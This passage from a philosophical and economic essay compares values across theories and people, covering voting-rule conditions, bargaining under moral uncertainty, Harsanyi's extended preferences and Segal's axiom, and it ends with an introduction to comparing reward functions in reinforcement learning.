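A person who gives credence to several theories is much like a group of voters, with credences in place of numbers of votes. Social choice theorists have worked out which voting rules satisfy which conditions, and two of those conditions are directly relevant to matching.

*Neutrality* requires that the names of the options make no difference. If we swap the names of two options throughout a problem, they swap places in the final ranking and nothing else changes. Each option's values on all the theories move together. In Armstrong's relabelling, by contrast, one theory's values move to different options while the other's stay where they are. Neutrality therefore presupposes a match, because we must know which value on one theory belongs with which value on the other before we can move them together.

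*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ranking of two options depend only on how the voters evaluate those two. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 version allows only each voter's ranking of the two options to count, while Amartya Sen's later version also allows the numbers each voter assigns to them. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that Arrow's version combines Sen's with a separate assumption that the numbers convey only each voter's ranking and cannot be compared across voters. A rule that adds up values at a fixed exchange rate satisfies Sen's version but not Arrow's, because it depends on how strongly each voter prefers one option to the other.

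### When only the numbers matter

Sen's form has a surprisingly strong consequence. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of utility functions.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every theory values two options equally, they are equally good overall.
- *Independence*, in Sen's form.

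The *welfarism theorem* states that such a rule must rank options by their lists of numbers alone. The name comes from the usual application, where the numbers represent people's welfare.

*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives a proof that replaces one option at a time. Suppose that in one problem x is worth 3 and 0 on two theories, y is worth 1 and 2, and the rule ranks x at least as high as y. In another problem, x′ has the same values as x, and y′ has the same values as y. To show that x′ must rank at least as high as y′, we pick an option r that is neither y nor y′.

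1. We imagine a problem where x and r are both worth (3, 0) and y is worth (1, 2). By independence, x still ranks at least as high as y. By Pareto indifference, r is as good as x, so r ranks at least as high as y too.
2. We imagine another where r is worth (3, 0) and both y and y′ are worth (1, 2). The same two conditions now imply that r ranks at least as high as y′.
3. We imagine a third where r and x′ are both worth (3, 0) and y′ is worth (1, 2). It follows that x′ ranks at least as high as y′.
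4. By independence, this ranking also holds in the problem we started with, because x′ and y′ have the same values there.

Only the options' numbers remain. Once Nora's table records a lie as −1 on the strict theory, for instance, the fact that it is a lie cannot further influence her choice.

But a number without a unit may leave out something important. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark 2016) gives an example in which two people have well-being of 40 and 70 under x, and 50 each under y. Society prefers x, which has the higher total. Then everyone's well-being halves, to 20 and 35 under x and 25 each under y. Society now prefers y, because it gives priority to the worst off whenever anyone falls below a threshold. If we then halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to 40 and 70 under x and 50 each under y, though nobody is better off. Society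 should still prefer y, but independence requires it to prefer x, because it preferred x when the numbers were the same before.

Morreau and Weymark therefore let a rule depend on the measurement scale, and apply independence only between problems that use the same scale. A rule would need a similar provision to handle someone whose values fade as Meursault's did, because we can't tell from a table of numbers that less is at stake than before unless we know that the unit has stayed the same.

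### Which comparisons a rule may use

Economists use *invariance conditions* to specify what the numbers mean. Under each condition, certain changes to the numbers must not affect the final ranking, so a rule that meets the condition can't use any information those changes would destroy.

Expected choiceworthiness needs comparable units but not comparable levels. The corresponding condition allows us to multiply every theory's values by the same positive factor and add a different constant to each theory. We can see what this permits by comparing two rules at equal credence. One adds up an option's values, and the other uses only its lowest value on any theory. Option P starts with values of 4 and 0 on the two theories, and option Q with values of 1 and 2.

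| Change to the numbers | P | Q | Better by total | Better by lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0 | 1, 2 | P | Q |
| Double both theories | 8, 0 | 2, 4 | P | Q |
| Add 10 to the second theory | 4, 10 | 1, 12 | P | P |
| Double the second theory only | 4, 0 | 1, 4 | Q | Q |
| Take square roots on both theories | 2, 0 | 1, 1.41 | Q | Q |

Adding 10 to every value on one theory reverses the lowest-value rule's ranking, which depends on whether 4 on one theory is more than 0 on the other. It doesn't change the ranking by totals, since both options gain the same amount. Taking the square root of every value has the opposite effect, because it preserves the order of the values but not the sizes of the gaps between them. d'Aspremont and Gevers recommend comparable units without comparable levels to those who want to rely as little as possible on comparisons between people. The same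 condition suits someone who has an exchange rate between her theories but no view about where their zeros lie.

If we give up comparable units as well, each theory's values can be multiplied by their own factor and shifted by their own constant. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. With three or more options and a universal domain, every rule that satisfies independence and respects unanimous strict preferences makes one voter a dictator, whose ranking always prevails. My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship of this kind.

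Independence allows us to look at only two options, and for a single pair the only usable information in a theory's values is their order. Each theory still provides ratios of differences, but such a ratio requires at least three options. With only two, we can turn values of 1 and 0 into 100 and 7 by multiplying by 93 and adding 7, or into any other two numbers in the same order.

### A conflict with three options

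A small example shows the problem without the full theorem. Suppose a person has equal credence in u and v.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

If she has no common scale and compares just a and b, she knows only that a is better on theory u and b is better on theory v. Swapping the names of the theories and the names of the options gives her the same problem again. If she ranked a above b, she would also have to rank b above a, so the two must tie. The same argument applies to a and c. But if b ties with a and a ties with c, then b should tie with c, even though b is better than c on both theories.

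Outcomes a and b tie when the exchange rate k is 1, while a and c tie when k is 3. Normalising each pair separately uses both rates, because the gap between a and b is 2 on each theory, whereas the gap between a and c is 3 on u and 1 on v. The person could then exchange b for a, and a for c. Each exchange would seem to leave her no worse off, yet c is worse than b on both theories.

With more theories, narrow rules can produce the full cycle of preferences that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord objected to. Suppose a person has a credence of 1/3 in each of these theories.

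| Option | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When only two options are available, equalising ranges or variances makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so she prefers the option that most of the theories favour. The first and third theories favour A over B, the first and second favour B over C, and the second and third favour C over A, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option she started with. If she used one scale for all three options, the options would tie.

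To avoid the conflict between u and v, she has to give something up. If she uses My Favourite Theory, with some way of breaking the tie in credence, she gives up equal treatment of the theories. If she normalises each pair separately, she gives up consistent ranking, and if she uses an exchange rate, she gives up the assumption that the theories have no common unit. She could also give up independence and let c affect how she ranks a and b.

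### What the Borda count compares

The Borda count violates independence. It gives an option one point for every option that a theory ranks below it. Relative utilitarianism, the rule with scores from 0 to 1 that Karni and Weymark studied, also violates independence.

| Options available | Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | Borda count | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| a, b and c | Relative utilitarianism | 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
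| a and b | Either | 1 | 1 | – |
| a and c | Either | 1 | – | 1 |

Both rules rank b first when a, b and c are all available, but rank a and b equally when c is absent. Neither rule needs an exchange rate as an input.

Arrow and Sen concluded from the impossibility theorem that acceptable social choice requires comparing welfare between people. Many economists now regard rules like these as counterexamples, and say that one can either compare welfare or give up independence. Baccelli thinks this contrast is misleading, because giving up independence helps only by making other comparisons possible.

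In the example, b is a third of the way from the worst option to the best on u, and c is halfway on v. These fractions stay the same however we rescale either theory, so relative utilitarianism can compare them without assuming common units. Baccelli counts them as information about welfare. The Borda count compares how many options lie below each option. Baccelli counts that as information about a person other than their welfare, since a place in a ranking isn't an amount of welfare.

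Baccelli's revised claim is that a rule without a dictator that respects unanimity must compare individuals' welfare or some other information about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered the claim that social choice requires comparing something, and doubted that it was "very profound", since even picking a dictator involves a comparison. Baccelli replies that the claim identifies what the main ways around Arrow's theorem have in common. His argument covers most, but not all, of the rules economists have proposed.

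I find his diagnosis persuasive for theories too, but it doesn't support any particular rule. Being able to compare fractions across theories doesn't mean that equal fractions represent equal amounts of value.

Baccelli also points to a less familiar solution, which keeps independence and needs no common unit. If every utility function has a fixed zero and only positive values, we can multiply the values instead of adding them. Suppose one option is worth 4 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and another is worth 1 and 2. Their products are 4 and 2. If we multiply the second theory's values by 10, the products become 40 and 20, and the ranking stays the same. But d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that a fixed zero is something we compare across people, since it might mark the worst alternative for each of them. Few value theories have such a zero, so we would have to choose an outcome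 and measure every theory's values from it.

### Bargaining between theories

John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950, measures each person's gain from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put theories in the place of the parties and weight them by credence. If d is the disagreement point and p is the credence in the first theory, the person should choose the option A with the highest value of

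N(A) = (u₁(A) − u₁(d))ᵖ · (u₂(A) − u₂(d))¹⁻ᵖ

Each additional theory adds a factor to the product. She may also choose a lottery between options, but not anything worse than d on either theory. Adding a constant to u₂ has no effect, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying u₂ by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by 1,000¹⁻ᵖ, so the best option doesn't change.

A case adapted from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) shows what this achieves. Floodwater threatens 30 giraffes in shaft A of a mine and 60 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 16 giraffes and 32 canaries. (These numbers are larger than the original's, where the number of survivors doesn't quite match the values in the table.) The person choosing gives equal credence to Peter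 Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Total, giraffes constant | Total, canaries constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 30 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| Block B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 120 |
| Block neither | 48 | 24 | 72 | 144 |

She should save the canaries if a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, but the giraffes if a canary's life does. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the bargaining method by supposing that, without an agreement, a lottery would decide which view to follow, with chances equal to her credences. This lottery is worth 45 on Singer's view and 22.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 3 more on Singer's view and 1.5 more on Kagan's, and no other option or lottery has a higher product of gains. She should therefore block neither shaft,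 whichever animal's value she holds constant across the two views.

### The disagreement point as a match

The method still depends on a match, because someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Applying several of their suggested disagreement points to a, b and c at equal credence shows how much the result depends on this choice.

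| Disagreement point | Value on u | Value on v | What the person should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, if that means c | 0 | 1 | b |
| The worst available value on each theory | 0 | 0 | A 1/4 chance of a, otherwise b |
| The worst value on each theory, leaving out c | 1 | 0 | An even chance of a or b |
| An even chance of each theory's favourite | 2 | 1 | An even chance of a or b |

Doing nothing is a single outcome with a value on each theory, and we can set both values to zero. We can do the same with a lottery. When a person is dividing money, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the outcome in which each theory determines how a share of the money equal to her credence in that theory is spent. Setting the worst value on each theory to zero instead pairs two different outcomes, c on u and a on v, because they have the same place in each theory's ranking.

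Bargaining also produces an exchange rate, although it doesn't start from one. Let G₁ and G₂ be the gains that the chosen option brings over the disagreement point. In the logarithm of N, a small improvement on either theory counts in proportion to the credence in that theory divided by its gain. One extra unit on the second theory is therefore worth G₁ / G₂ units on the first. In the mine, this rate is 3 / 1.5 = 2, between the rates of 1 with giraffes constant and 4 with canaries constant. Anchoring would give the same rate if we assumed that moving from the disagreement point to the chosen option was equally valuable on both theories.

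### Options that should make no difference

Nash's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives is easy to confuse with Arrow's and Sen's. It requires the choice to stay the same if we remove some options but keep the chosen one. The weighted product meets this condition as long as the disagreement point stays fixed, but removing or adding an option can move that point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who has four grant applications and divides his credence between a view that counts all sentient species and a view that counts only humans.

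| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are clearly not a serious contender, but adding them can make cash win. Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst available value on each view. Without the rat experiments, the product of gains is 5 × 9 = 45 for eradicating the disease and 0 for the other two options. With them, it is 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash. Equalising ranges has the same defect. Adding the rat experiments raises the exchange rate from 1 to 7, and cash overtakes eradicating the disease by 80 to 78.

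Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring every option that is worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on any other. This solves the problem for both methods, so it doesn't favour bargaining over normalisation.

Bargaining does worse when one choice is part of a larger one. Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or give it to homeless people. Under each theory, one of these decisions matters far more than the other.

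| Combined choice | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, the obvious compromise is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. This gains 19 on each theory when the worst values are the disagreement point. Suppose she instead bargains over each decision separately, with the same rule for the disagreement point. When there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, the weighted product is highest for a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to its credence, however much is at stake. She would toss a coin for each decision, and the expected value would be 0 on both theories instead of 9.

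Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should consider them together. This seems right for Jenny, but it is less helpful for someone whose choices are years apart and too complicated to plan in advance.

In their 2019 manuscript, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder verdict from the version published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

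Its main attraction is that no theory gains influence merely by using larger numbers. A near-absolutist theory on which a lie is as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives would have no more influence if the figure were 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But a theory with little credence can still prevail if disagreement would be a disaster according to its rival. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory on which options A and B are better than disagreement by 1,000 and 999, and 1% credence in a theory on which they are better by 1 and 2. The weighted product is about 933 for A and 939 for B, so she should choose B.

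Like matching variances, bargaining also ignores Clara's reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both her theories.

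## Matching positions across people

Clara can compare her two theories because pleasure appears in both. Two people often have something in common too, but it may not be a shared outcome. If Ann and Bob apply for the same job, the state of affairs in which Ann gets it is a success for her and a disappointment for him. "I get the job" means much the same to each of them, although it describes a different state of affairs when Bob says it. We can match outcomes across people by *state*, which keeps the facts fixed, or by *position*, which swaps the people.

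Suppose Ann and Bob share a flat, so each would benefit a little from the other's salary. The table gives the value of each state on each person's own scale.

| State | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the job | 10 | 8 |
| Bob gets the job | 4 | 20 |
| Nobody gets the job | 0 | 0 |

Let k be the number of Ann's units that equal one of Bob's. Ann gains 6 of her units if she gets the job instead of Bob, and Bob gains 12 of his if he gets it instead of Ann. To maximise their total gain, the firm should choose Ann if k is below 0.5 and Bob if it is above. We can find k by assuming that some step up from "nobody gets the job" is equally large for both.

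| Step assumed to be equally large | Match | k | Who should get the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "Ann gets the job" | State | 10/8 = 1.25 | Bob |
| To "Bob gets the job" | State | 4/20 = 0.2 | Ann |
| To "I get the job" | Position | 10/20 = 0.5 | Either |
| To "my flatmate gets the job" | Position | 4/8 = 0.5 | Either |

Both state matches equate one person's gain from having a job with the other's gain from having an employed flatmate. This shrinks the interests of the person whose success we use as the anchor, so the job goes to the other person. The position matches give a tie, because Bob gains twice as much as Ann would in the same position. If Bob gained only 4 from Ann's success, the last row would give a rate of 1, and we would have to choose which of the two positions to match.

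Matching by position assumes that the position matters equally to whoever occupies it. If Ann has been out of work for a year and Bob has another offer, the description "I get the job" leaves out something important. We could add these facts to the description, and then each person's health, ambitions and tastes.

### Being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi ranked *extended alternatives*, each of which consists of being a particular person, with that person's tastes, in a particular state. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Each of them can also rank the four combinations of being Makena or Laurence and eating meat or fish.

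Anyone who ranks lotteries over such alternatives has an exchange rate between people. Suppose Carol thinks the best position is being Bob with the job, which we set at 1, and the worst is being Ann when nobody gets it, which we set at 0. She finds being Ann with the job as good as an 80% chance of the best position and a 20% chance of the worst, so it is worth 0.8. By the same method, being Bob when nobody gets the job is worth 0.4.

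If Carol respects Ann's and Bob's preferences about their own lives, Ann's 10 units span 0.8 on Carol's scale, and Bob's 20 units span 0.6. One of Ann's units is then worth 0.08 and one of Bob's 0.03, so k is 0.375 and Ann should get the job. Carol can also compare levels. If Bob gets the job, Ann's position is worth 0.32, which is less than the 0.4 Bob would have if nobody got it.

But suppose Dev ranks the same positions as best and worst, and puts being Ann with the job at 0.6 and being Bob when nobody gets it at 0.1. His rate is 0.75, so he would give the job to Bob. To avoid such disagreements, Harsanyi claimed that everyone would rank extended alternatives the same way if we described them fully enough.

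Harsanyi argued that differences in taste always have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. These descriptions leave out the causes of the tastes, and Harsanyi thought both people would have the same preference once the causes were included. Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested counting the ability to enjoy wine, as well as the wine itself, among a person's goods.

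Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that even if everyone agrees, Harsanyi must also assume that preferences between lotteries measure differences in well-being. If Carol's preferences partly reflect her dislike of risk, her rate of 0.375 does too.

### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where Harsanyi's argument goes wrong. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on her age, t. We can represent them by

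U = (t / 100) · log c + (1 − t / 100) · log e

For 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.89 at age 50 to 4.01 at age 80. It might seem that she likes getting older. But if we divide U by t/100, we get a second function that ranks comfort and excitement in the same way at every age:

V = log c + (100 / t − 1) · log e

For the same amounts, V falls from about 7.78 to 5.02. We can't infer what she thinks about ageing from either change, because age determines her preferences here and isn't one of the things she is ranking.

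Harsanyi confuses these two roles. A complete psychology might give one formula that predicts everyone's extended preferences from their genes and history. That formula would still give a different ranking for each history, and no information about how those rankings compare.

Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He values knowledge now, though he knows he wouldn't value it the same way if he were an adviser. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding the causes of each person's values to the description doesn't remove this difference, because Broome's own career still shapes how he ranks the more detailed lives.

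Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. A person who took on all of Ann's characteristics would keep nothing of his own personality, so Ann's life would be exactly as good for anyone else as it is for Ann. Broome accepts this, but the conclusion that everyone has the same extended preferences also requires that people prefer whatever would be better for them. Carol's preference can't make it true that Ann is better off than Bob, so that premise holds at most for people who are rational and well informed. Broome doubts even that, because he sees no irrationality or ignorance in either the academic or the adviser. He thinks there may be no fact about which of their lives is better.

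This removes Harsanyi's reason for expecting agreement, but an economist might still hope to combine Carol's and Dev's rankings into one. Greaves and Lederman argue that combining rankings can fail even where they agree. Suppose Ann and Bob could both have busy lives or both have quiet ones. Each wants a busy life but thinks it would be terrible to be the other person and have one.

| Rank | Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking |
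|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being Bob, quiet | Being Ann, quiet |
| 2 | Being Ann, busy | Being Bob, busy |
| 3 | Being Ann, quiet | Being Bob, quiet |
| 4 | Being Bob, busy | Being Ann, busy |

Ann and Bob each prefer a busy life to a quiet one for themselves. If people's preferences about their own lives determine what is better for them, a busy life is better for each. But both also rank Ann's quiet life above Bob's busy one, and Bob's quiet life above Ann's busy one. If we respect these unanimous preferences as well, the comparisons form a cycle in which busy Ann is better off than quiet Ann, who is better off than busy Bob, who is better off than quiet Bob, who is better off than busy Ann.

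We could prevent the circle by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives, as Harsanyi did. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of justifying this requirement has a serious cost:

- Ordinary standards of rationality and information don't support it. Someone who despises a banker's values might coherently prefer that, if she came to have them, they would go unsatisfied.
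- We could require people to prefer one life to another whenever it is at least as good. Then any two lives about which rational people still disagree must be incomparable. In a large country, one person who considered education a bane would be enough to prevent us from saying that an educated life was better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.
- We could count preferences as rational only if they match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone rational would then agree, but the account would be circular, because it was supposed to derive those facts from rational preferences.

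The first two options do not give us the comparisons we wanted, and the third assumes them. This is a strong case against deriving comparisons between people from preferences alone, but we might still be able to compare people in some other way.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler objects to an earlier step, in which Harsanyi asks people to imagine being someone else. For example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, must compare a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led by considering which of them she would rather be. But a person born in 1980 couldn't have been born in the first century BC, so Sue is ranking impossible situations.

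Sue could leave out the attributes she can't have, but they might matter to how well the life goes. She could instead imagine that she is Cleopatra, as an actor might. Adler replies that people judge fictions differently from real lives, and that Sue might prefer a tragic life in a story because it is dramatic. We could also ask what she would prefer if she had forgotten who she was, but then she would lack information that a well-informed preference requires.

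Greaves and Lederman think this objection fails. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes "I am Hume" without believing that Heimson is Hume. If such beliefs make sense, so do preferences of the same kind. Sue also doesn't need to forget who she is, since a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick. This seems enough to show that extended preferences are meaningful, but it doesn't show that Sue's preference would track how well Cleopatra's life went.

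Adler argues separately that a person's preferences among positions might not match how well off people are in them. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. Someone who cares equally about all five might not mind which of them she was, because the distribution would be the same in every case. Yet the richest person is better off than the poorest, other things being equal.

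He therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two possible lives for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She doesn't have to imagine being anyone else, and caring about Cleopatra directs her attention to Cleopatra's well-being.

This doesn't work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so Adler asks her to judge directly who is better off. He admits that his account explains well-being partly by judgements about well-being, but compares this to explaining red as the colour that looks red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman object that his account abandons the original project of deriving comparisons from preferences, though that may not matter to someone who only needs a match.

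Adler doesn't expect everyone's judgements to agree. He suggests pooling them, so that one person counts as at least as well off as another if every observer thinks so. Suppose Carol and Dev reach their earlier numbers by judging well-being, and we apply the same rule to gains and losses. The rule gives no verdict about the job, because Carol's rate favours Ann and Dev's favours Bob. But a policy under which Ann lost 6 and Bob gained 20 would be worthwhile at both rates, since Bob's gain equals 7.5 of Ann's units at Carol's rate and 15 at Dev's.

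With more observers, the rule would settle fewer cases, much as in the example of the person who thinks education is a bane. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) argues that rough comparisons are still enough for many decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor. He also thinks people have some practice at making them. For example, someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two minds that may differ considerably.

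### Equally bad dictatorships

Observing Ann and Bob more wouldn't necessarily give us a precise rate. Choices alone don't show how strongly each person wants something, as with the two travellers who ranked their destinations alike. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, argues that facial expressions and words help only if we assume that people who are alike in every observable respect have equally strong preferences, and we can't observe whether that is true.

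List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees that evidence leaves the comparison open, but argues that we can settle it without being arbitrary if we give certain states special moral significance. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, gives this significance to the states in which one person gets everything. Segal (1996), the working-paper version, defines a social policy as a rule for dividing whatever resources a society turns out to have. His key axiom is that people agree that all policies that always give everything to one person are equally bad.

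With his other axioms, this implies that the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, person i's weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is the highest utility they could get from society's resources. This is because a dictatorship by i has a total value of wᵢ · Mᵢ, which must be the same whoever the dictator is.

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine to divide. Ann values each loaf at 1 and each bottle at 3, and Bob values them at 6 and 4. Ann's utility from receiving everything is 40 and Bob's is 100.

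| Division | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Unweighted total | Segal's weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets everything | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Bob gets everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Ann gets the wine, Bob gets the bread | 30 | 60 | 90 | 1.35 |

Adding the raw numbers makes Bob a dictator, while Segal's rule gives each person the good they value more relative to the other good. As with anchoring, the choice of units doesn't affect the result of Segal's rule.

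The axiom works like a position match because it counts "Ann gets everything" and "Bob gets everything" as equal. It doesn't require us to know that Ann and Bob would enjoy everything equally. People could accept it as a fair compromise, though someone who was sure that Ann would enjoy the bread and wine far more might reasonably think her dictatorship less bad than Bob's. The exchange rate also depends on the resources. It is 0.4 here, but it would be 30/40, or 0.75, if the wine were all that Ann and Bob would ever have.

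Dhillon and Mertens reach a similar rule differently, by weakening Arrow's axioms for combining rankings and applying them to preferences over lotteries. They say the main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer requires society to ignore changes in how strongly people prefer one option to another. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

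Harsanyi's 1955 theorem helps to explain what these arguments add. It assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that society must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Karni and Weymark find them by considering one fixed set of preferences and requiring impartiality between two people who disagree. Dhillon and Mertens instead consider how society's ranking should respond to different sets of preferences, and Segal considers how society should divide different amounts of resources.

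In the example with bread and wine, relative utilitarianism gives the same weights as Segal's rule, because everyone's best outcome is getting everything and their worst is getting nothing. In the job example, matching by range and matching by position can give different rates. With the original three states, scaling both people's values from 0 to 1 gives a rate of 0.5, the same as matching by position. But if the firm might instead hire Ann's former boss, which would be worth −10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, Ann's range doubles. Relative utilitarianism then raises the rate k to 1 and gives the job to Bob, while matching by "I get the job" still gives 0.5.

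### Whether theories have positions

We can swap Ann and Bob because both appear in the states of affairs they are ranking. Nora's utilitarian and strict theories don't appear in the states of affairs she is ranking, so we can't swap them. The closest thing to a theory's position is a situation in which people follow that theory.

A counterpart of Segal's axiom would require someone with equal credence in two theories to regard always following one as no better than always following the other. Like the relabelling argument, this would lead Raphael to follow whichever theory he believed more. The axiom is also less attractive for theories than for people, because Bob goes without food if Ann gets everything, whereas theories, as Sepielli pointed out, have no claims to fair treatment.

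A few theories differ only in which position they favour. Suppose one theory counts Ann's interests double and another counts Bob's double. Swapping Ann and Bob turns each theory into the other, so Ann getting the job under the first theory matches Bob getting it under the second. An exchange rate of 1 between the theories seems reasonable here. Two forms of nationalism, each favouring a different country, might be a more realistic example. Total and average utilitarianism treat everyone's position alike, so swapping people changes neither theory and can't help us compare them.

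Extended alternatives carry over more easily. Riedener's pairs of a theory and an outcome are much like Harsanyi's pairs of a person and a state. The conditions Riedener uses to define comparisons between theories closely resemble those of Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people. When Vera judged that a death would be equally bad whichever of her theories was true, she made the same kind of judgment that Carol made about Ann and Bob.

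Some of the objections also apply to Vera's case. If moral truths are necessary, at least one of her theories couldn't have been true, so she has the same difficulty as Sue Dean. Broome's point about people's differing values matters less on Riedener's view, because the comparison depends on the person who is uncertain, so Vera doesn't have to agree with anyone else. If MacAskill is right that the comparison is a fact independent of Vera, a disagreement between her and someone equally well informed raises the same problem as the one between Carol and Dev.

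Greaves and Lederman recommend two other ways of comparing people, and both have counterparts for theories. The first uses the structure of each person's preferences, for example by treating outcomes as equally good for two people if they hold the same place in each person's ranking. Greaves and Lederman cite an unpublished 2014 paper by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on comparing theories as one source for this approach. The second treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare across people, much as MacAskill treats choiceworthiness as a quantity like electric charge.

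Lockhart also applies a method for people to theories when he draws his comparison with an election, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord apply their statistical rules to both people and theories. Hedden is more doubtful about such transfers because he thinks theories have nothing comparable to people's shared biology.

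## Comparing reward functions in one environment

To compare two people or two theories, we must decide which outcomes correspond. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, this decision is usually easy. Two reward functions for the same task score the same labelled events, so we can match each event with itself. We then have to measure how much the two sets of scores differ in ways that affect behaviour.

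An *environment* has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A *transition* is one step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. A *reward function* R gives every transition a number, R(s, a, s′). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value J is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward function therefore ranks policies much as a utility function ranks lotteries.

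Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices or demonstrations, and then need to know how close it is to the right one. They could train a program on it and watch how the program behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that bad behaviour may only show that the training failed, while good behaviour can hide a mistake in the reward function. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, then C, then B. The program correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

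### Why raw distance misleads

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can go straight to its charger, where it stays for good, or go through the kitchen on the way. The discount factor is 0.5. The table gives three reward functions and the total reward for each route.

| Move or route | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to charger | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kitchen to charger | 15 | 3 | 15 |
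| Staying at the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, direct route | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Total, through the kitchen | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The kitchen route scores 4.5 higher than the direct route under both R₁ and R₂, while the direct route scores higher under R₃. But the Euclidean distance between the rewards for the four moves is 12.7 for R₁ and R₂ and only 6 for R₁ and R₃. This distance also depends on scale. Multiplying R₁ by ten moves it a long way without changing any decision, whereas 0.01 · R₁ and −0.01 · R₁ are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

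R₂ comes from R₁ by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. We give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

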